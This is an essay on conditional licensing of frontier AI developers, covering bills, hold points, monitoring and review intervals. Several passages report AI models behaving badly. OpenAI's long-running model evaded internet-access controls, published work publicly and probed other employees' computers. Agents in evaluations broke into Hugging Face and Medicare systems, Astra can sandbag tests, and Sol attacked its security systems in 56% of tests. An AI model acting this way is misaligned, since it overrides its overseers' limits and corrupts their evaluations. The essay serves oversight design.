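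Congress did not enact the framework, and Altman changed his mind. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill, S. 2938, that September. According to the text on Congress.wiki, it would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without meeting the bill's duties to a federal evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

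Like a licence, the bill bans deployment by default. A developer could lift the ban by taking part in the tests and supplying the information that officials asked for, even if it did not pass. The minimum fine would also be small for a large company. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so the fine would be less than 1% of its revenue.

### Licences, duties and powers to stop

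The table compares seven measures as they stood in December 2026, starting with those closest to a licence.

| Measure | Permission needed | Main conditions | Term or renewal | Independent review | Power to stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar bill (US) | To develop an advanced model, and again to deploy it | File a plan before development; give officials access | No end date in the sponsors' summary | A new federal department, with an expert advisory board | Disconnect, alter or disable a system; withdraw authorisation | In committee |
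| Jayapal's charter (US) | To operate as an AI company, and to release a high-risk system | Quarterly safety certificates; an independent chief safety officer | 10 years | Government test sites; certified nonprofits | Inspectors can trigger a shutdown | Framework, not introduced as a bill |
| ControlAI's licences (US) | To train large models, run large data centres or build applications | Risk plans; shutdown procedures; checks on customers | None given | The regulator | Order a shutdown | Campaign proposal |
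| FRONTIER Act (US) | None | Risk framework; incident reports; audits | Ongoing assessments of the largest developers | Licensed verification organisations | Emergency order against an imminent catastrophic risk | In committee, under revision |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | None, but the developer must notify | Test the model; reduce serious risks; report incidents | None | The Commission can appoint outside experts | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | In force |
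| California's SB 53 | None | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | The developer reviews its framework yearly | Not required | None | In force |
| Australia's plan | None announced | Security controls; risk management; incident reports | Duties change with new standards | Required | None announced | No draft law |

The first three are licences, because they would make the work illegal until a named company had permission. Jayapal's charter is the only one of the three with a stated expiry date. The other four impose duties, and two of them also let a government stop a model it considers dangerous.

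### Duties without a licence

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations (FLOP) to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, but it does not need the Commission's approval to release the model.

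This is close to what the IAEA calls notification, but with much heavier duties. The Commission's powers are closer to those of a licensing authority. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers who breach these duties up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The main difference from a licence is that the Commission must justify acting against a product that people may already be using, as the NRC had to when it considered shutting the Davis-Besse reactor in 2001.

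The Act has time-limited approvals only in its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, which have not yet taken effect. Under these rules, some AI systems will need a certificate from an outside body, valid for at most four or five years depending on the type. The certificates will cover uses such as biometric identification, not the training of frontier models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and send it summaries of how they assessed the risks of using their models internally. These summaries give officials some information about internal deployment that outsiders rarely see.

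*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on the law, presents SB 53 as a middle course between acting too early, which may entrench bad rules, and waiting, which leaves people exposed to serious risks. The law lets companies design their own precautions and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later rules.

A conditional licence responds to the same dilemma, but it makes a developer with weak evidence wait, whereas SB 53 lets the developer carry on as long as it publishes the evidence it has and follows its own framework.

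SB 53's penalties are also small for the companies it covers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company subject to the main duties. With annual revenue of $500 million, such a company takes in about $1.4 million a day.

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to register with the state. Registration will let officials know whom to supervise, but it does not require developers to convince them that a model is safe.

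Two other Californian measures deal with outside review, which SB 53 leaves to the developer. In its 2025 form, SB 813 let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer favour this exchange of certification for legal protection. AB 1405, as drafted the same year, required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Certification by the regulator did not prevent dishonest auditing in Gujarat.

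Australia plans to go further than California on outside review. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate six duties for every frontier AI company that wishes to operate there. According to the law firm Piper Alderman, companies would have to maintain security at every stage, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, rapidly notify the government of incidents, publish a safety framework, and respond to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce the duties, with technical advice from the country's AI Safety Institute.

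The last of these duties would work somewhat like the EU's review of industrial permits. But the government has not published a draft law, a start date or a definition of a frontier AI company, and it has not settled how much access the evaluators will have. Under the plan, companies must meet the duties to operate in Australia, so Parliament could fairly easily turn it into a licence by making them show that they comply before they start operating.

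### Licensed auditors and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that check AI developers, but not the developers themselves. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the US House of Representatives with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees the same day.

The FRONTIER Act would make developers' duties depend on their size, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). These duties would include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The largest developers would also undergo continuing assessments by licensed bodies that BillTrack50 calls "independent verification organizations", which would judge whether a developer's framework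 reduces catastrophic risks enough.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes how the assessments would work under a draft from June. The verifiers would assess each developer twice a year, and whenever the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, asked. They would send their reports to the director and could refer violations to federal and state attorneys general. They would have to refer violations if they found an imminent catastrophic risk.

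The duty to refer would get auditors' findings to officials, which prosecutors say did not happen at Brumadinho. But it works only if verifiers admit what they have found, and licensing alone will not ensure they do if developers can choose, pay and replace them.

The June draft also had a time limit, but it applied to developers' duties rather than to a licence to operate. The provisions on duties and audits would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, so developers would have gained if Congress did nothing.

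The FRONTIER Act's strongest power is the emergency order. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could use it to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Because the power covers internal use, it would extend to unreleased models such as the agent in the Medicare case.

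The standard for issuing an order is demanding. According to PolicyRisk, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. Ten separate attacks that each caused $200 million in property damage would not meet this definition, even though the total would be $2 billion. The Secretary would also have to find that the risk was imminent, which is difficult when the evidence is a worrying test result rather than an attack in progress.

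The Medicare incident would almost certainly not have met this test. Under a licence condition on monitoring, a regulator could still have dealt with OpenAI's slow detection before a worse incident. ONR can order a shutdown under condition 31 without meeting such a test.

A developer that received an order would have good reason to obey it. PolicyRisk gives civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, or about $3.65 billion if one violation lasted a year. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

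Trahan has been rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The original would override state laws on the same subjects, while the new version would override only weaker ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him.

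*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), based on reporting by Reuters, describes a draft bill by the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Under the draft, the government could block the release of a model that it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a legal duty to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. As of mid-September, the senators had not published a text or agreed how much power the government should have.

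The government can block a release only if it knows one is coming and has seen enough evidence to object. A licence would require the company to provide that evidence and wait for approval. Under the Senate draft as reported, the government may have to find grounds to object before the developer is ready to release.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain a way to shut down their AI systems. This is a sensible requirement, but the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only once a system had begun causing certain catastrophic incidents.

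### Proposals that require permission

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest of the bills before Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

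After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These two permission points resemble ONR's hold points before the first concrete is poured and before the first chain reaction.

Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that developers would also have to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure. Regulators today have much less access. The department could adjust the definition of "advanced" AI as the technology changed, which would stop the rules from becoming outdated. However, a company planning a large data centre could not be sure which models would need approval by the time the centre opened.

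Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order a developer to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative, and that the company could lose its authorisation to operate. The sponsors call the harshest penalty for companies "the corporate death penalty", and Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports prison terms of up to 20 years. The power to disconnect a single system may be the most useful of these, because officials can use it without closing a whole company.

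How much the department would license depends on what the bill bans outright. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "precursor" characteristics, such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

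On a strict reading, some current models may already be illegal under this definition. For example, Astra can deliberately underperform in tests, which is a way of deceiving humans. The department would then have few frontier models left to license, and the bill would work mainly as a ban. On a looser reading, most new frontier models would go through the approval process. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but that does not establish which of the most capable ones it would ban. A developer might be able to make a banned model legal by removing its dangerous capabilities under the department's supervision.

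Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, proposes to license AI companies as well as their models. Her National AI Charter Act, released as a framework on 1 October 2026, is based on the licensing of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that every AI company would need a charter and have to get it reapproved every ten years. This renewal requirement is stricter than the rule for national banks, whose charters no longer expire.

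Ten years is a long time in AI. A charter granted when OpenAI released ChatGPT, in November 2022, would run until late 2032. The framework relies on other checks between reviews. Executives would certify their companies' safety and compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury. High-risk systems would have to demonstrate their safety in isolated government facilities before release, and officials and certified nonprofits could test them in use. Federal inspectors could trigger an emergency shutdown directly. With these checks, the ten-year review would mainly be a chance to reconsider the company itself, including its management and record.

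Congress would grant the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more. A new authority, funded by charter fees, would approve the smaller companies and supervise every chartered company afterwards. This division of approvals seems the wrong way round, because the largest companies generally train the most capable models. Their applications therefore need the most technical judgement, and a vote in Congress is a poor way to get it. Congress would also face the same pressures as the Malaysian ministers who decided on Lynas.

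The framework also does not define an "AI company". It would forbid a company to own both AI infrastructure and AI systems, but Amazon, for example, sells computing power and other firms' models and also develops its own. Many of the framework's conditions deal with competition, jobs and copyright instead of safety. A charter could cover all of these, but a regulator with so many goals may find it harder to decide which breaches justify revoking a company's charter.

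ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed three separate licences. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require a training licence for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the same threshold as in the EU. Applicants would have to submit plans for reducing risks and for shutting down a dangerous system. Anyone who built an application on a licensed model would have to obtain an application licence and declare the application's purpose.

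The third licence would apply to data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. At that speed, training a model at the 10²⁵ FLOP training threshold would take 100 million seconds, or a little over three years. A developer that wanted to train such a model in months would therefore need a much larger data centre or several data centres. Operators above the limit would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were, which would give the regulator a way to detect unlicensed training even if the developer didn't report it.

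ControlAI's proposal would automatically approve an application if it was substantially similar to one already licensed and added no significant capabilities. This would save the regulator a lot of work, but someone has to judge whether a new application really is similar. British nuclear inspectors face the same problem when a licensee puts a modification in too low a safety category. The proposal is also meant to ban AI that lacks a robust safety case, but a wording error reverses the meaning. It gives no expiry date for any of the three licences.

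None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses and has to be introduced again. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. President Trump has resisted sweeping federal oversight of AI, so a licensing law would probably need substantial Republican support.

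### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies have also set conditions for themselves. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Anthropic's 2023 promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if their abilities outgrew the company's safeguards. This looked much like a hold point. OpenAI and Meta later made similar promises.

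Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy containing it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic did not need anyone's consent for this change, whereas a British nuclear licensee needs ONR's agreement to relax a limit that ONR has approved.

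The new policy does reflect a real problem with voluntary conditions. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to less careful rivals, and the public may be no safer. Suppose a company gains 30 from a pause by avoiding an accident, but loses 10 if all its competitors pause too and 60 if it pauses alone. It has a net gain of 20 from a joint pause and a net loss of 30 from pausing alone, so it has reason to break its promise even if it would welcome a rule that bound everyone. A legal condition can bind every developer within a government's reach.

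Under SB 53, a large developer's safety framework is more binding than a promise but less binding than a licence condition. The developer must follow the framework it has published, and California can fine it if it does not. But the developer can change the framework without the state's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If Anthropic's promise had been part of such a framework, the company could still have dropped it.

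The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker than SB 53. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the six signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. They signed voluntarily, and no court can enforce the accord. Under existing consumer law, American regulators can act against a company that deceives its customers about what it does, but that law is of little use against a company that openly withdraws a promise before breaking it.

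## What would a conditional licence for a frontier AI developer contain?

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because nobody outside the company had to agree. A licence would give a regulator the power to refuse such a change, but only for the activities the licence covers. Its drafters therefore have to start by deciding which activities require permission.

### The company, the model or the activity

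The scheme in *Certified Safe* approves the model and leaves out the products that other firms build on it. This approach suits aircraft, whose designs change little after approval, but AI developers often retrain a model after releasing it. A model is also more dangerous when it can use the internet than when it only answers questions in a chat window. And a company could hold a certificate for every model it sells while running an uncertified one on its own servers.

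Licensing only the company would leave a gap, because a well-run company can still train a dangerous model. Licences for single activities, such as ControlAI's training licence, cover the dangerous step, but a company might cut its security team between applications.

A workable licence would combine the three. It would name the company, as a British nuclear site licence does, and permit very little at first. The company would need written consent to start a large training run, use a new model internally, release it to the public or publish its weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work). The company would support each request with a safety case for that model. Firms that only build products on the model would need no licence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify their decisions, also excludes these firms.

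The regulator has to know who needs a licence before it can know what their models will do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that computing power has been a useful guide because regulators can track it and use it to predict roughly how capable a model will be. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, takes so many chips and so much energy that regulators can see which companies are scaling it up. *Certified Safe* therefore sets its licensing threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and lets the regulator add smaller models with unusual designs.

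However, the largest training run that OpenAI held back in 2026 was reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. *Certified Safe* counts this stage towards its threshold, but an extra RL run might add little to the total while greatly increasing what the model can do. The licence therefore needs a second trigger based on the model's ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) provides a precedent, as the company now monitors all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

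In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory, "capability-based" national safety rules. A model's capabilities are more directly related to the hazard than the computing power used to train it, but a developer can measure them only once the model exists. Regulators should therefore use computing power to decide who has to apply for a licence and capabilities to decide how strict its conditions are.

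### Why permission to release comes too late

A licence that applied only to public release would not have covered the agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal, because OpenAI was running it in an internal evaluation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another unreleased model, designed to work on one problem for very long periods. When it met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models usually gave up. It once got past controls on internet access and published its work on a public website. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour.

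Testing can also cause harm, even when no customer is using the agents being tested. In the summer of 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The third danger that a release permit misses is theft of the model's weights. The weights amount to a single computer file, and *Certified Safe* points out that anyone who obtains it is in the same position as if they had trained the model, without paying for the training. The file exists as soon as training ends, and partial versions exist before that, so a regulator that first checks security at release may do so months after the weights could have been stolen.

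Developers' own rules can leave a similar gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has deployed externally, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

### A specimen licence

The licence in this table is an illustration, not a draft law. The five-year term and the three-day deadline are invented.

| Clause | What it requires | Where it comes from |
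|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee | The company holds the licence for five years and keeps enough money and qualified staff to run its models safely | ONR's conditions 12 and 36; Jayapal's charter for the idea of a fixed term |
| 2. Limits | Keep all training and use within the limits identified in the safety case | ONR's condition 23 |
| 3. Hold points | Get written consent before a large training run, internal deployment, public release or publication of weights | ONR's staged consents; *Certified Safe*; the Sanders-Casar bill |
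| 4. Monitoring | Monitor every agent that uses tools, and pause it if staff cannot clear a serious alert within 30 minutes | OpenAI's practice since August 2026 |
| 5. Incidents | Notify the regulator within three days of finding a serious incident or near miss, and report fully within 15 | SB 53 for the 15 days; *Certified Safe* for near misses |
| 6. Access | Admit evaluators to the company, and give them unfiltered models and original records | The Australian committee's proposal; AISI's tests |
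| 7. Reviewers | The regulator appoints them and pays them from a levy on developers | The Gujarat experiment |
| 8. Lifting conditions | The regulator publishes the test for relaxing a limit when it imposes the limit | The problems at Davis-Besse and Boeing |
| 9. Review | Submit a new safety case every six months; no more capable models until the regulator accepts it | The short permissions at Hunterston B |
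| 10. Suspension | The regulator can stop one activity, ability or model; the company keeps an earlier approved model ready | ONR's condition 31; California's suspension of Cruise; the Sanders-Casar bill |

Clause 2 is a goal-setting condition, like most of ONR's. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with broad principles of this kind, with regulators and outsiders closely checking how companies apply them, and moving to specific rules as knowledge improves. They argue that regulators do not yet know enough to write detailed rules but can judge whether a company's practices are adequate. They accept that stricter rules might be better from the start if that is wrong. The clauses on deadlines, access and appointment can be exact from the start, because checking compliance with them, such as whether a report arrived within three days, does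 not depend on a theory of AI.

### Consent for a training run

Before a developer could train a large model under *Certified Safe*, a board of government officials and independent experts would examine its application. The application has five parts:

- a full description of the model, its training data and its planned uses;
- a timetable that shows the computing power for each stage;
- forecasts of the model's abilities at several points during training, each with a tolerance range;
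- safety measures strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the forecast;
- proof that the data centres can keep out the thieves that such a model would attract.

The other protections depend on the forecasts. Developers have a reason to forecast accurately, because overestimating a model's ability means paying for unnecessary precautions, and underestimating it may mean having to stop partway through training. The board could order a pause if, for example, a model already matched the best existing models a third of the way through training and seemed likely to improve much further. A developer could still submit a range so wide that no result would fall outside it, so the regulator should demand precautions that suit the top of the range.

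A safety case for training has to be made before the finished model can be tested, so it has to use evidence from smaller runs and show that the company could contain the model even if it behaved badly. In early sketches of such arguments, Anthropic said that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system, and that a full case could run to hundreds of pages.

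A limit on that probability is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. OpenAI relies on three layers of protection: alignment (training the model to behave as intended), monitoring and security. Suppose a training run has a 10% chance of producing a model that tries to break out, monitoring misses 10% of such attempts and the security barriers fail against 10%. If the monitor and the barriers fail independently, the chance of an undetected breakout is 0.1%. But a model clever enough to fool the monitor may also be clever enough to beat the barriers. If both fail in exactly the same cases, the chance rises to 1%, even though each still fails only 10% of the time. Reviewers should therefore spend much of their time examining how the layers could fail together.

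Regulators would have little experience to guide them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate on safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent". But developers have written down thresholds that a safety case could address. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at AISI explain how a developer can use a safety case to determine whether a system meets the thresholds in the developer's own safety framework. Under a licence, the regulator would decide whether the developer's safety case succeeded.

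### Consent for internal use

A developer should need consent before its staff use a new model, and before anyone tests it with live internet access. If such tests were exempt, a company could avoid the hold point by calling its work an evaluation. Both the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins happened during evaluations.

A developer seeking consent could base its evidence on what OpenAI did after its long-running model misbehaved. OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of the model's actions. Its older controls judged actions one at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but added up to something staff would never have approved. A regulator would want test results from tasks as long as the real ones, run with the tools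 the model will have in use, and proof that the company can stop the model and go back to the previous one.

Clause 4 would turn one of OpenAI's own rules into a legal limit. When its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches. A company that dropped the monitor would cut its combined computing bill for the models and the monitor by about a sixth, which is tempting when competitors are spending less on safety. If every licence requires monitoring, no licensed developer can gain an advantage over the others by dropping it.

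### Consent for public release

*Certified Safe* proposes that, while a model is in training, the regulator write a list of requirements for its release and the developer plan an experiment to test each one. This process is copied from aviation, where requirements can be exact. For example, an aircraft's emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Few requirements for an AI model are as easy to state or as clearly connected to safety.

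Astra's release shows how hard it is to decide what refusal rate a licence should require. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. This is a large improvement, but if each attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who makes ten attempts still has a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model. OpenAI has other layers, including filters and a search for suspicious accounts, so the true risk is lower. A licence should therefore set the pass mark for all the layers together, against an attacker who can keep trying.

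Under *Certified Safe*, the regulator would have full access to the model and could repeat any of the developer's experiments. It would repeat a sample of them and could keep the selection secret, so that the developer could not take extra care over only the results that would be checked. It could also build up a set of tests that no developer had seen. Consent would come with a document listing the permitted uses, and any other use would be illegal.

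The regulator could consent to the use of only some of the model's abilities. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities before expanding access for defensive work. The specimen licence would let the regulator impose this kind of limit.

### Consent to publish the weights

Publishing weights needs the strictest test because the regulator can't reverse it. Anyone can then copy the weights, run the model without monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. *Certified Safe* suggests that when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, testers should consider retraining the model in the same way to bring out its worst behaviour.

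The safety case for publication therefore can't count refusals, filters or bans on suspicious users, and the 91.5% figure for Astra would be almost irrelevant. The developer would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, with a large margin for better tools that people may invent later. A model's failure in a test is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability. A cautious regulator would first require a period of supervised public use through the developer's own servers, so that the model can still be withdrawn.

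### Evaluators inside the company

Clause 4 requires monitoring and clause 6 lets outsiders search the records, because the deadlines in clause 5 would not have helped OpenAI notice the Medicare access any sooner.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed embedded evaluators, who belong to an outside organisation but work inside the developer. The NRC's resident inspectors at American reactors have a similar role. An evaluator who is present every day can read the original records, question the engineers and see a test fail before someone reruns it. But a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can restrict what they see or ask them to leave. Clause 6 would make either step a breach of the licence.

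The regulator should choose the evaluators and pay them from the levy, as the Gujarat results suggest. Some evaluators may hope to work later for a developer they evaluate, and barring them from joining it for a year or two after the evaluation would reduce that conflict of interest. Evaluators may also grow friendly with the developer's staff if they see them every day, so the regulator could move evaluators between companies every couple of years and have a second team repeat some of their tests without warning.

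The evaluators should send their draft findings to the regulator as well as the company. The regulator would have to protect trade secrets, or developers would have a fair reason to resist.

### Tests for relaxing the conditions

Each limit needs a test for relaxing it and a reason to bring it back. These are possible versions:

| Limit | The regulator relaxes it when | The regulator restores it when |
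|---|---|---|
| Frequent checks during training | Three checks in a row fall within the forecast range | A check falls above the range |
| Internal use by a small group | Evaluators find no serious failure in 3,000 records that they drew at random | The monitor misses a serious failure |
| Restricted cyber abilities | A team chosen by the regulator cannot get past the safeguards in an agreed number of hours | Someone finds a reliable way past them |
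| No publication of weights | Retraining by outside experts does not bring out the dangerous ability | It cannot, once copies exist |

By the rule of three, 3,000 records without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 0.1%. The regulator should therefore let a developer that passes this test serve a larger group of users, but not allow unlimited use, and should require a larger sample at the next step.

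### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused several kinds of work in 2026 and later resumed at least part of each. These pauses are the closest thing to a trial of AI hold points, but no regulator took part, and the company decided when to resume in every case.

| What OpenAI paused | What came before it resumed | What it published as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of its long-running model | It replayed a small set of past tasks with new safeguards | A general description of the results, with examples of what the safeguards missed |
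| Research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | It checked each type of work separately | A description of the new controls |
| Its largest planned RL run | It introduced new safety and security requirements | A statement that the requirements were in place |

The long-running model had the best-documented restart. OpenAI said the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and that it judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It gave examples, which let readers question that judgement. In one, the model explored other computers on the company's network without a good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to other employees. A regulator might have rated that as more severe. OpenAI restored only limited access, and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

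The pauses after the Hugging Face break-in were broader. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped RL training on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its systems. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay to Astra's release. OpenAI did not need the government's consent to end the delay.

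The restart of the largest RL run is the hardest to judge from outside. On 18 August OpenAI said that the run would stay on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations established "more evidence of alignment". It restarted the run ten days later. On 1 September OpenAI said it had done so after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It did not give the results of the smaller runs or mention an outside reviewer in that statement. OpenAI may well have had the evidence it wanted, but it did not publicly give that evidence as its reason for restarting.

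The same announcement gave results from a test that OpenAI had based on the Hugging Face break-in. It let a model attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI presented these results in support of Astra's release, but the restarted run was for future versions. Training can change a model's behaviour, so Astra's good result is only indirect evidence about its successors.

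These were real pauses. OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and it kept holding back some smaller runs after the largest one restarted. A licence would have added a test written in advance, a decision by someone with no stake in the model and a published explanation. Licensing would probably also have taken longer. ONR typically allows three months for a decision, and a regulator that spent that long on a question that had taken ten days would need to show that the extra time had improved the decision.

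### A review every six months

The time a regulator needs for a decision also limits how far apart its reviews can be. Suppose a relevant ability doubles every four months, and the company's safeguards would still be adequate for a model four times as capable as today's. The safeguards would then remain adequate for two doublings, or eight months. If the regulator needs two months to review a new safety case and act on it, it must start that review within six months.

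Over a five-year licence with no reviews, the ability would double 15 times, growing almost 33,000-fold. No developer could write a credible safety case for such a range. Clause 1 can still license the company for five years, because its management and finances change more slowly than its models, as long as clause 9 requires a new safety case every six months.

The interval depends heavily on each assumption. It falls to four months if the ability doubles every three months, or if the regulator needs four months instead of two. It falls to two months if the margin is a factor of two.

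OpenAI's cyber classifications offer a rough check on how often a licence should be reviewed. OpenAI first released a model it treated as "High" in cyber ability in February 2026, and it classed Astra as "Critical" on 1 September. A review six months after the February release would have fallen in August, when OpenAI was discovering the change. An annual review would have come about five months after Astra was classed as "Critical".

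OpenAI may already work to a similar timetable. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. But OpenAI does this review itself, whereas clause 9 would require the regulator to accept a new safety case.

*Certified Safe*, by contrast, would not require regular renewal of approvals for individual models. It relies instead on inspections, incident reports and repeated tests after release. This is reasonable for a single model, because its weights do not deteriorate with age as Hunterston's graphite did. A released model becomes more dangerous mainly when its developer retrains it or someone gives it better tools. The overall hazard from a developer grows faster, because the developer keeps replacing its models with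 more capable ones.

This difference makes it easier to decide what should happen when a review is late. The developer could keep running its approved models within their existing limits, but could not train or deploy anything more capable. Customers would keep their service, and the developer would still have a strong reason to finish the review. An old model that new tools have made more dangerous is an exception, and the regulator should test it again with those tools.

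The doubling time in this calculation has to come from some measure of ability. A common choice is that of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR measures the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled person, and estimates the longest tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts. This measure is useful because long tasks require planning and persistence, and persistence made OpenAI's long-running model hard to control.

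Task length is still only a proxy for hazard. METR's tasks come largely from software work, so performance on them is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A 50% success rate may be too low for a business, but an attacker who can safely try ten times can manage with a much lower one. The hazard may also jump when a model passes a particular threshold, and barely change during the doublings in task length before and after it.

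The risk from a model depends on how it behaves as well as what it can do. Astra is better than Sol at finding and exploiting security flaws, yet in OpenAI's test it made none of the attacks that Sol attempted. If that result holds in ordinary use, the danger of misuse has risen while the danger of the model acting on its own may have fallen, and a single doubling time cannot describe both. The regulator should calculate a separate interval for each serious hazard and use the shortest.

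### Suspending a developer with many customers

Suspending a large developer's whole service would hurt many people who had done nothing wrong. Businesses may have built a model into their customer service, accounts or software, and some could not replace it quickly. A regulator that could only suspend the whole service would hesitate to do so, for the same reason that Britain would hesitate to close EDF's reactors.

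However, many of the worst hazards arise before customers are involved. If the problem is a training run or an agent inside the company, the regulator can stop that work without interrupting the public service. The developer would fall behind its rivals during the suspension, a serious penalty for a company that depends on having the best model.

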